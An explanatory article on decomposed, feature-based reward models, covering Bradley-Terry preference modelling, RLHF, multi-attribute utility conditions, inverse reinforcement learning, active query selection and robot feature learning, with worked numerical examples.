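# Decomposed reward models: learning rewards from interpretable features

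## What does it mean to build a reward from features?

A decomposed reward model scores several features of an outcome separately, such as the accuracy or length of an answer, and then combines those scores into one number. Researchers build such models mainly for large language models, where a single opaque score usually determines which behaviour training will strengthen. Economists and decision analysts were already splitting preferences into attributes in the 1960s, and the conditions they worked out for doing so still apply.

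A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy tries actions, receives rewards for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. One line of code can express everything the room's owner wants, by giving a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

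### Learning the reward from human judgements

Nobody has managed to write a rule that scores how good an answer to a question is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a standard reinforcement learning problem that lacks only a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the text with that fragment added. The reward is missing because most writing has no equivalent of winning a game. Lambert makes the same point with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no answer key settles which is better.

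People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves, and having them choose costs less. The usual training data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts an apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other recommends saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. The judge prefers the first. A reward model is a reward function learned from thousands of such records.

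Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts that model to work. Developers take a language model that can already predict text and fine-tune it on example answers. They collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. The policy then writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

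E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the response and E the average over the policy's responses. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method ChatGPT largely reused, Lambert puts the scale at roughly 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Current recipes have many more stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Some methods, notably direct preference optimization, train the policy on the pairs themselves and skip the separate reward model, which leaves no separate score to take apart.

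Getting from "A beat B" to a number takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. The logistic formula follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

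The prediction depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. Adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, so the zero level is arbitrary for every prompt. The size of the unit depends on how noisy the judging is. If all the rewards are doubled, the formula describes a more decisive judge with the same tastes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems right. The model doesn't require human values to really be a single number.

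### Features, weights and a rule for combining them

The standard reward model is a language model with a different last layer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a network that turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and a linear layer, called the reward head, that maps the embedding to one score. The reward head multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. The score is therefore already a weighted sum, but nobody can say what most of the numbers in the embedding stand for.

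A decomposed reward model puts components that a person can examine separately in place of that anonymous list. It has three parts. The features, f₁ to fₙ, are measurable properties of a response that may affect its reward; a designer can define them by hand, another model can score them, or training can discover them. Each weight fixes how much one unit of a feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Weights can be negative: in one prompt that Lambert reproduces for generating rubrics (lists of weighted written criteria), an essential criterion carries up to 5 points and a common pitfall carries −1 or −2. Last comes the aggregation rule, the way the component scores combine into one reward. The simplest rule gives the linear reward:

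r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 1 on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and weights those scores by 2, 1 and 0.5. Answer A is accurate but long and rather cold. Answer B is shorter and warmer but makes more mistakes.

| Feature | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
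| Brevity | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward | | | | 2.2 | 2.3 |

B wins by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with these weights prefers A with probability σ(−0.1) = 0.475, close to a coin toss. A single-score model would have produced only the totals, 2.2 and 2.3. The table also shows why B wins. A leads by 0.6 on accuracy, but B leads by the same amount on brevity and is also ahead on warmth.

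Someone who disagrees with this verdict can see which weight to change. If they raise the accuracy weight to 3, the same answers are ranked in the opposite order: A scores 3.1 against 2.9, and the probability of preferring A becomes σ(0.2) = 0.55. The two scores are equal at an accuracy weight of 2⅓.

The aggregation rule matters as much as the weights. If the designer replaces the weighted sum with each answer's lowest feature score, A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6, and improving A's accuracy can't raise its reward. A sum allows compensation, where high scores on some features make up for a low score on another. B's brevity makes up for its mistakes in this way, and a policy can learn to exploit such trade-offs during training.

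### When a sum is the right rule

Adding two features together in a reward assumes something about somebody's preferences, and that assumption can be false. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, gives the conditions under which it holds. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) explains these conditions simply for problems such as siting power stations, where cost, wildlife and public health all count.

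Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the exchange rate between them stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. With the weights above, 0.1 of brevity is worth 0.2 of warmth whether the answer is excellent or hopeless. A reader who stops caring about warmth once the facts are wrong violates this condition. With three or more attributes and no uncertainty, an additive score exists if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, given some technical assumptions such as a consistent ranking.

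Reinforcement learning does involve uncertainty, however. The policy samples its responses and training maximises the average reward, so the reward function has to rank gambles as well as individual answers. In Keeney's example, one plan is certain to kill half the fish in a stream, and another has an even chance of killing all or none of them. The expected loss is the same, but most people would choose the first plan. A reward that is linear in the number of dead fish scores the two plans equally, so it doesn't capture this preference. A curved function of that number can, and a designer may use that function as the feature.

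The condition for gambles is utility independence, which means that preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Keeney's *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976) shows why this condition is stronger than preferential independence, the corresponding condition for sure outcomes. A sure outcome is a gamble with no uncertainty, so utility independence implies preferential independence, but the reverse does not always hold.

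With three or more attributes, suppose one of them is utility independent of all the others, and every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. Keeney's theorem then leaves only two possible forms for the utility u. It is either additive,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or multiplicative,

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂) … (1 + k·kₙuₙ)

Here each uᵢ is the utility of one attribute alone, scaled from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is its scaling constant. The extra constant k describes how the attributes interact. When k is positive, success on one attribute raises the value of success on another; when k is negative, it lowers that value. As k approaches zero, the product becomes the sum.

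A reward can be written as a sum over attributes exactly when preferences satisfy additive independence, meaning that preferences among gambles depend only on the odds for each attribute taken separately. One test is to offer someone a choice between two coin flips. The first is between an accurate, warm answer and an inaccurate, cold one, and the second is between an accurate, cold answer and an inaccurate, warm one. Both flips give an even chance of accuracy and an even chance of warmth, so under an additive reward they must have the same expected reward. But a person might well prefer the first flip because they think a friendly tone makes a wrong answer more dangerous. No pair of weights on accuracy and warmth can represent that preference.

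The designer can add a feature for the combination, such as accuracy multiplied by warmth. The reward is then still linear in its features, but it is no longer additive in the original two and is harder to interpret. Keeney was not very worried about cases where the conditions fail, because an additive or multiplicative form may still be a good approximation, or the analyst can fit different forms in different regions. That is sensible advice for comparing a handful of sites for a power station, but it is less reassuring when an optimiser will search a huge space of responses for the places where the approximation is worst.

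### What people want from decomposition, and three senses of "interpretable"

A reward built from features can be inspected and corrected, as the three-feature example shows, and it can also be personalised. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, note that if 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other, a single reward function that always picks the majority's answer leaves the 49% unhappy every time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a line of research that similarly argues that one scalar may be too limited when users disagree or when helpfulness has to give way to harmlessness.

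Barreto and colleagues respond by using the same features for everyone and fitting separate weights for each person. Once the features are fixed, adapting to a new person also takes less data, because it only requires estimating a short list of weights by logistic regression. In their experiments with simulated raters, about 30 ranked examples were enough to adapt well. They also say that a linear form should make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, and that engineers could add handcrafted features for agreed measures such as safety or factuality.

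Yet the features in that model are outputs of a neural network and have no names. A reward can therefore be decomposed, personal and easy to adapt even if people can't tell what its features measure. The word "interpretable" obscures this because people use it for three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the feature has a name. Anyone can type "helpfulness" above a column of numbers.

A stronger claim is that a component's name is accurate, meaning that its score rises and falls with the property it names. This is hard to ensure when the component is trained on human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. A component trained on such judgements could be labelled "helpfulness" but mostly measure length.

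Another claim is that the feature drives the score. This can be false even for a perfectly accurate feature, because a feature's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies. If every answer a policy produces scores between 0.4 and 0.6 on warmth, and warmth has a weight of 0.5, then differences in warmth change the reward by at most 0.1.

Even a feature that passes all three tests may not be what the judges cared about. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces this to the preference pair, which records which answer won but not why. If most winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed and polite, training may raise the weight on detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where neither affected the choice. Someone inspecting the model would then see a correctly named politeness feature with a large, real effect on the reward, but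 would be wrong to conclude that people had asked for politeness.

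## How are the weights learned once the features are given?

Suppose a designer has fixed the list of features and can measure each one. The unknown is then the weight vector w, which holds one number per feature, and the evidence about it is what people do, choose and say. Most methods for learning w amount to applying Bayes' rule:

P(w | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | w) · P(w)

P(w) is how plausible a weight vector is before any feedback arrives, and P(feedback | w) is the chance that someone with those weights would give that feedback. Demonstrations, comparisons and spoken remarks need different formulas for P(feedback | w), but all are evidence about the same w.

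### Learning from demonstrations

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts with the example of driving, which requires trading off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down the weights for these trade-offs. They therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

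The method relies on a convenient property of linear rewards. Take each feature, add up its values over a whole drive, discount later moments by a factor γ per step, and average over many drives. The resulting list is the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. If the reward is w · φ(s), the policy's expected total reward is simply w · μ(π). A learner whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's therefore earns within ε of the expert's reward, for every weight vector of length 1 or less. It can perform as well as the expert even if nobody ever finds out which weights the expert had.

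The algorithm starts with a collection containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. The designer then picks a policy from the collection or lets the algorithm mix several of them.

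To test the method, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The learned policies reproduced all five. In two of the styles, the demonstrator hit other cars equally often but for different reasons, and this difference shows in the learned weights but not in the raw collision counts. In one, the demonstrator left the hard shoulder to hit cars in the right lane, and the weight on collisions was 0.108, the largest of the six reported. In the other, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic, and the weight on collisions was only 0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane.

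Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees only that the behaviour will score well, and nothing about the weights. This is enough to copy a driver on the same road, but not to interpret the weights or use them in a new setting.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two sources of ambiguity. Many weight vectors explain the same behaviour, including all zeros, under which every action is equally good. Many mixtures of policies also produce the same feature totals. They proposed choosing the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated totals and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it adds no preference the data don't require. That distribution is

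P(path) = exp(w · f_path) / Z

where f_path is the total of each feature along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable, and the gradient for finding them is very simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

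If real trips average 8 miles of motorway and the current weights predict 5, the gradient for motorway miles is +3 and the weight goes up. Learning stops when the predicted counts match the real ones, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still applies.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns, and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used in training. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best other method that learned weights. The gain over that method is small, but the weights are easy to interpret because the researchers could convert them into the seconds of driving time equivalent to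 each turn or mile of local road.

The maximum-entropy rule settles which distribution over paths to use. It can't choose between weight vectors that predict the same distribution.

### Comparisons cut the space of weights

When only two paths are possible, Ziebart's formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With a linear reward, the difference r_A − r_B is w · f_A − w · f_B, so

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(w · x), with x = f_A − f_B

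This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs x are the differences between the two responses' features, and the label is which response won. The course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, from Stanford, present the model in this form. The gradient again depends on the difference between the observed and expected results. Each pair contributes (y − p) · x, where y is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability of A winning under the current weights, so a result that already had a high probability barely changes the weights.

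The two answers from the earlier table show what a single comparison teaches. A led by 0.3 on accuracy but trailed by 0.6 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, so x is (0.3, −0.6, −0.2). If the judge never makes mistakes and picks B, then w · x must be negative:

0.3·w_accuracy < 0.6·w_brevity + 0.2·w_warmth

Each possible weight vector is a point in three-dimensional space. The vectors that score the two answers equally form a plane through the origin, and the judge's choice rules out every vector on one side of it. With weights of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth, the plane lies at an accuracy weight of 2⅓, where the two answers tied before. Another comparison, with different feature differences, gives a plane at another angle, and after enough comparisons only a narrow cone of weight vectors remains.

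A real judge makes mistakes, so an answer should make some weights less plausible without ruling them out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer "B" multiplies the plausibility of the weights (2, 1, 0.5) by 0.525 and that of (3, 1, 0.5) by 0.45. The answer is very weak evidence for the first set of weights over the second, because both predict a near tie.

### Choosing the next question

Since some comparisons teach much more than others, it pays to choose them carefully. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had a computer construct pairs of car trajectories that obeyed the physics of driving, and asked people which they preferred. The program picks the pair that maximises

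min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

where E averages over the weights that are still plausible. Each term is the share of that distribution, its "volume", that one answer would remove. Taking the smaller term protects against the less helpful answer. For a judge who makes no errors, the ideal question splits the plausible weights in half, and ten such questions leave about a thousandth of them. In the driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose or construct their questions.

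The person has to wait while each question is computed, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) generated questions in batches of ten. This required more answers in total but less waiting. According to the Stanford slides, the simulated car drove erratically before any questions, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that the volume removal formula also gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. The judge can only guess between them, so each answer has probability 0.5 under every weight vector. The formula counts either answer as removing half the volume, when it actually removes none. The method had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually got stuck on a more useful pair. Even then, the question could be too hard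 to answer. For example, a robot that has only narrowed its owner's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Their remedy is to maximise information gain:

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the program cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when a person who knows their own tastes would answer confidently. For identical trajectories, each term is one bit, so the gain is zero. This criterion takes no more computation than volume removal, and people in the user study found the resulting questions easier.

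Both criteria are meant to identify w itself, which may be more than a designer needs, because a question that distinguishes two weight vectors is wasted if both lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites work showing that criteria based mainly on uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal for this kind of learning.

### Shi and Knox: from objectives to weights

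The methods described so far start with a finished list of features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts one stage earlier, with a plain-language description of the task, and uses a three-step process.

In the first step, the designer lists every objective and asks why each one matters. Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes both matter because they save money, so "minimise cost" replaces them. This procedure comes from Keeney's later work on clarifying values before comparing options. The designer then finds a measurable outcome variable for each fundamental objective, such as the price of the trip in dollars or its duration in seconds.

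The list will usually be too long, and some variables will be expensive to measure. The second step is therefore to draw a graph of which variables cause which others and look for the cheapest set that covers the important ones. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose passenger satisfaction costs 10 units to measure, and its only causes in the graph are jerky motion and trip duration, which cost 1 unit each. Measuring the two causes covers satisfaction for 2 units.

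Shi and Knox prove that finding the minimum-cost cover is the same problem as finding a minimum cut in a network of pipes. Each variable is a pipe with capacity equal to its cost, and the causal links have unlimited capacity. The minimum-cost cover is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, when removed, stops all flow from the root causes to the variables that matter. Standard max-flow algorithms find it quickly even for large graphs.

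Coverage does not guarantee an accurate reward, though. It requires a designer who knows every arrow in the graph, and it depends only on those arrows, not on the shape of the relationships they represent. If discomfort grows with the square of the jerk, a reward that is linear in jerk will misjudge violent manoeuvres even though satisfaction is covered.

The third step fits the weights by cutting. The possible weights start as a box. At each round, the algorithm computes a central point of the remaining region, builds a pair of hypothetical outcomes whose dividing plane passes through that point, and asks which is better. Whichever answer comes back, a substantial part of the region goes. The number of questions needed is

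O(n log κ), with κ = nR/ε

where n is the number of reward terms, R the radius of the starting box and ε the permitted error. For five terms, a radius of 1 and an error of 0.001, κ is 5,000 and n·log₂κ is about 61. The O hides a constant factor, so this is not a literal count of questions, but it does show how the cost grows. Making the error ten times smaller adds only about 17 to the 61.

This guarantee assumes that every answer agrees, without noise, with one fixed set of true linear weights. One mistaken answer puts the true weights on the discarded side of a plane, and no later answer can bring them back. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row would be less than 5%. People can also err systematically, for instance by ignoring some features.

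The procedure would not reveal the mistake. Every new plane passes through the inside of the remaining region, so some weights remain whichever answer is given, and the constraints never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage. It is one if the judge is perfect, but someone who tossed a coin for every answer would also finish with a small, conflict-free region. The questions also get harder as the region closes in on the true weights, because planes through its centre describe near ties unless the designer makes the hypothetical outcomes more extreme. Sadigh's probabilistic version gives up the clean guarantee, but later answers can outweigh an early mistake. Shi and Knox's paper contains proofs and no experiments, so it's not yet clear how their procedure would do with real people.

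### Feedback about the features themselves

A comparison between two responses yields at most one bit, but people can often explain their choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to comparisons of driving styles and treated every answer as evidence about the same underlying reward. Their robots learned faster and matched users' preferences better.

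Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people say whatever they liked. In their game, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher who could see the values sent chat messages after each round. The researchers reduced every message to a sentiment score and a list of the features it was about, and then fitted

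sentiment = f · w + noise

by Bayesian linear regression. "I think Yellow is bad" becomes a score of −16 for yellow. Praise such as "Keep it up excellent" becomes +17 for the features of everything the robot had just collected. "Top left would have been better" becomes +17 for the objects in that corner.

The team first recorded 104 pairs of people playing the game, then paired 148 new teachers with three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds.

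| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal: uses only the sentiment that people express | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic: also draws conclusions from what people leave out | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic model did remarkably well, considering that the human learners could see their score after each round and the artificial ones could not. It extends the literal model by counting a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and by lowering the weights of the features each message doesn't mention. The researchers tuned the size of these adjustments to the game, and a teacher with different habits could mislead the model.

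What people say also depends on how independently the learner will act. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions, such as telling a mushroom picker to take the spotted red one, with descriptions, such as saying that blue mushrooms are worth −2. In their simulations, the learner earned more from instructions when it would act only once or twice, and more from descriptions over longer runs. This is because the value of blue applies to every blue mushroom, whereas an instruction helps only when the mushroom it names is there.

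Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combined comparisons with both kinds of detail. Their system asks which of two mushrooms a person prefers, which they prefer on each feature, and which features decided the matter. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

(1 − β) · (error on whole mushrooms) + β · (error on single features)

and β = 0.5 worked best. The system then makes new data out of silence. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and didn't mention its weight, the program swaps the two mushrooms' weights and keeps the same winner. The original pair and the swapped pair have opposite differences on that feature, so together they push its coefficient towards zero. With five unmentioned features, there are 31 ways to swap one or more of them, and a single answer becomes 32 training examples.

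The shortcut assumes that an unmentioned feature could not have changed the choice. But a person may leave out a feature they care about because another one mattered more in that pair. To limit the resulting errors, Peng and colleagues swapped only values that appeared in the pair. They also note that swapping is hard in text, because nobody can exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

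In simulations with six mushroom features, the combined method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real people's descriptions. A study with 36 participants tested the effort involved. People who had to compare every feature took longer and found the job harder than people who only compared mushrooms. People who compared mushrooms and also described the important features in words showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, but 12 people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate difference. The experimenters also gave participants the reward functions to work from, which is easier than discovering and reporting one's own tastes.

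### When the data cannot settle the weights

More feedback doesn't always lead to the right weights. Suppose that in every training pair the more accurate answer is also longer, by the same amount on each feature's scale. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on accuracy and length then make identical predictions for these pairs. Their predictions differ when a short accurate answer is compared with a long inaccurate one.

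| Weights on accuracy and length | Training pair: A leads by 0.5 on both | New pair: C leads by 0.5 on accuracy, trails by 0.5 on length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Prefers A with probability 0.73 | Prefers C with probability 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine a single set of weights. More pairs of the same kind would not help, and neither would testing the model on held-out pairs from the same source. Fitting software will still return an answer. For example, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights selects (1, 1) over (2, 0) because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². That choice comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence about the judges.

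Perfect correlation between features is rare, but strong correlation is common and makes the weights harder to estimate. In ordinary regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of their estimated weights by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.95, the designer needs about ten times as much data for the same precision. It takes much less effort to collect a few pairs in which the more accurate response is the shorter one, or to ask the judges whether they cared about accuracy or length. Identifiability is even harder to achieve when the system learns the features as well as the weights.

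The overall scale of the weights is also partly conventional. If answers show only which side of a plane w lies on, then w and 10w fit equally well, so Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to a length of at most 1. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale from the judge's error rate. If some weight vector predicts every answer correctly, doubling it improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit unless the fit includes a penalty on large weights. Anyone comparing two judges should therefore compare ratios of weights. Even these ratios depend on the features' units, since a weight per word becomes a hundred times larger when the designer counts length in hundreds of words.

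If a feature never differs within a pair, its entry in x is always zero, so its weight doesn't affect the prediction and the comparisons provide no evidence about it. The Stanford slides give the information in one comparison as p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, and for such a feature the corresponding row and column contain only zeros. The weight stays at its starting value, which is usually zero. If no response in a dataset gives instructions for making a poison, the fitted weight on "gives instructions for making a poison" will be zero even if every judge would have been horrified by one. If the property that drove the judges' choices is missing from the list, its effect will show up in the weights of whichever listed features happened to accompany it.

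## How can a person teach a machine a missing feature?

Consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its reward has two features, the height of the cup above the table and the cup's tilt, and nothing about the laptop in the way. The owner sees the cup heading over the keyboard and pushes the arm aside. A common rule for learning from such a push compares the features of the corrected path with those of the planned one:

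new w = old w + α · (f_corrected − f_planned)

where α sets the size of the step. Few people push perfectly sideways. If the push also lifts the cup by 5 centimetres, the height feature goes up and its weight goes up with it. On later trips the robot tends to carry coffee higher, and it still carries it over the laptop.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed the same fault in a robot arm that could adjust only the weight on its distance from the table. When someone straightened a tilted cup, that weight changed and the arm's path began to oscillate.

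### Noticing the gap

Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule only shares out plausibility among the weight vectors on offer. The 2020 study therefore added a second unknown, β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour fits the reward:

P(path | w, β) ∝ exp(β · w · f_path)

β = 0 describes a person who moves at random, and a large β describes one who nearly always picks the best path. Doubling w and halving β gives the same predictions, so the researchers fixed the length of w at 1 and estimated w and β together. A weight vector gets a high β if the person's path looks sensible under it. If the path looks poor under every weight vector, β is low for all of them, and the robot can ignore the input or stop and ask.

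Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. When they steered it around a laptop and the reward had a laptop feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β on the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the reward had no feature, β was low for all weights.

A push needs a quicker calculation. The program finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push u did, and sets

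β ∝ 1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Suppose height is the only known feature. If a person pushes the robot 2 units up and 0.5 sideways, the squared effort is 0.25 more than the height change required. If they push it 2 units up and 10 sideways, the excess is 100, so β is 400 times lower. The less likely it is that the push was about a known feature, the less the program changes the weights. In a study with 12 more people, this method brought the robot closer to the intended behaviour when the relevant feature was missing, and made no significant difference when it was present.

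The test can overlook a missing feature or indicate one when none is missing. In one experiment, participants started from a different position beside the arm, and some who were protecting their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. The weight on the laptop feature explained their demonstrations well, so β was high and the missing feature went unnoticed. β can also be low because people find a feature hard to demonstrate. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best demonstration lowered the cup immediately and then moved it along close to the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, and a single demonstration like this was often inconclusive even though the feature was on the list.

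### Teaching the feature before the reward

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, somebody has to teach the robot that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach the feature on its own and then worked out its weight in the reward.

The person teaches with a feature trace, a motion along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach nearness to the laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move the hand away until the distance feels safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They don't have to assign numbers to the feature, which people do unreliably.

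Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it. A trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten traces give 4,650. The method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, so ten traces give another 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states whose values should match. If a trace starts or ends partway between the high and low values, the person can give a percentage.

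A small neural network takes the positions of the robot's joints and the objects and returns one number, f(s). Training adjusts it so that

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(f(s) − f(s′))

comes close to 1 for the ordered pairs and to 0.5 for the matching ones. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a single feature instead of the whole reward. The traces establish what counts as near the laptop, but not whether near is good or bad.

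The new feature's weight determines how it affects the reward. The program rescales the feature and adds it to the list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push that revealed the missing feature and updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, since people usually correct one thing at a time. The owner's push reduced nearness to the laptop, so the new weight becomes negative. Someone designing a reward from scratch can instead teach all the features with traces, then fit the weights to a few demonstrations using Ziebart's maximum-entropy method.

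An expert taught a real robot arm six features this way. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and nearness to the laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects was harder, and ten traces captured only its general shape. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because they couldn't use the real one during the pandemic. Their features were less accurate than the expert's on average, but much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to an untrained network.

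The researchers mainly compared teaching the missing feature first with end-to-end learning, in which one neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. When one feature was missing, they also gave this network the known features, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces. Teaching the feature first still produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, even when the novices taught the feature.

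Building the whole reward from scratch gave a less clear result. Both methods handled a reward with one simple feature, and with two or three features the feature-first method did better if an expert had taught them. It had no reliable advantage with the novices' features. The setup favoured the end-to-end network, which learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. But the result also suggests that errors accumulate across features, so a reward made entirely of noisy features may not help, even though one noisy feature beside two exact ones does.

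### Features that nobody has to name

Feature traces require a person who can pick out one feature and vary it. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, asked for something easier. They showed people three robot motions and had them choose the two most alike. A network maps each motion to a short list of numbers, and training minimises

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0 )

where A and P are the similar pair, N is the odd one out, d is the squared distance between their lists and m is a safety margin. The penalty vanishes once the odd one out is farther away by at least m. The system then learns each person's reward from ordinary preference pairs, using the shared list as its features.

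In simulation and in a user study, rewards built this way generalised better than those built on the alternatives, though the improvement was much smaller with real people. Some participants struggled to weigh the features against each other when judging similarity, so their answers may have reflected their preferences as well as what they noticed. The method is also a poor source of readable features, because the penalty depends only on distances, and rotating the whole space changes what each number measures without changing any distance.

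*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) selects features using only demonstrations. The candidates are the robot's state variables and second- and third-order terms built from them. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the logarithm of a path's probability equals its reward minus a constant. The program can therefore estimate how probable each demonstrated path is and use that as a stand-in for the unknown reward. It ranks the candidates by how well they predict this stand-in, keeps the best, and fits their weights.

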